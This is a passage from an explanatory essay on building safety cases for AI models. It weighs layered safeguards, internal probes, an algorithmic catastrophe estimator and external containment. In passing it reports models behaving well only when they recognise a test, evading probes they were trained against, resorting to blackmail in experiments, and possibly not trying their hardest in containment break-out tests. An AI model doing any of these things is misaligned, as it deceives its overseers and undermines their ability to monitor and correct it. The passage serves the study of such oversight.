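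Layers of safeguards provide less protection if they fail together. Three layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks will together miss only one in a thousand if their failures are independent. But if 5 per cent of attacks can defeat all three, at least 5 per cent will get through, however many similar layers the developer adds. Internal evidence helps because it can fail for different reasons from behavioural tests. For example, a model might learn to behave well whenever it recognises a test, while its activations still show that it has recognised one.

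This advantage disappears if developers train a model until the probes stop firing, since the model may learn to evade the probes without giving up the behaviour they are meant to detect. For a similar reason, OpenAI's guidelines call for hiding a model's written reasoning from automated graders.

### An explanation that only an algorithm can use

The Alignment Research Center hopes to find an algorithm that estimates from a model's weights how often the model would cause a catastrophe. A safety case could use this estimate directly, since people already rely on calculations they can't follow, provided they trust the method. Nobody would first have to list the ways a catastrophe could happen.

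This would answer the absence claim better than any partial explanation does, but nobody has yet made it work for a trained language model.

A working estimator would still leave gaps in a safety case. Someone would have to write a program that recognises a catastrophe. The estimate would also be an average over a stated range of inputs, so, like the bound from testing, it would no longer hold if the model received inputs outside that range. The developer could rerun the estimator on a different range, which would be less work than collecting billions of new tests, but would have to know which range to choose. And if the estimate were too high, it wouldn't show the developer what to repair, as finding a common cause would.

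### Limits outside the model

Others would rather not depend on reading dispositions at all. They would restrict what a model can reach, watch what it does, and make sure someone can stop it. Such limits resemble the program that accepts only legal chess moves, since they apply regardless of what the model is trying to do.

AI as Normal Technology reports that many security practitioners attribute the Hugging Face attack to neglected basic precautions. The newsletter also says that known methods would have prevented the attack, and argues that alignment alone will never be enough to prevent such incidents. It argues that companies should be liable for what their agents do, and expresses cautious optimism that external control can keep pace with more capable models if companies invest enough in it.

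OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company depends on such limits during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI relies more on alignment as a model gains wider access. The paper also draws the opposite lesson from the same attack, that nobody should rely on containment alone for highly capable models.

Seth and Sankarapu reply that external limits bound the risk as long as they hold, while internal evidence concerns a property of the model, which is often what laws address. They cite experiments in which better procedures for raising concerns made models much less likely to resort to blackmail, but the underlying tendency remained.

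External limits also do little to prevent harm that comes from the output people want. A model that gives medical or financial advice can do damage through an ordinary answer, even if it has no access to other systems.

An argument that relies on the limits still depends partly on claims about the model's dispositions. The developer has to show that the model can't get past the limits, which is also an absence claim, though about an ability rather than a disposition. OpenAI tests its containment by having its strongest models try to break out. If they fail, the containment may be good, or the models may not have tried their hardest. The attempts alone can't show which, so the developer also needs evidence about the models' dispositions.
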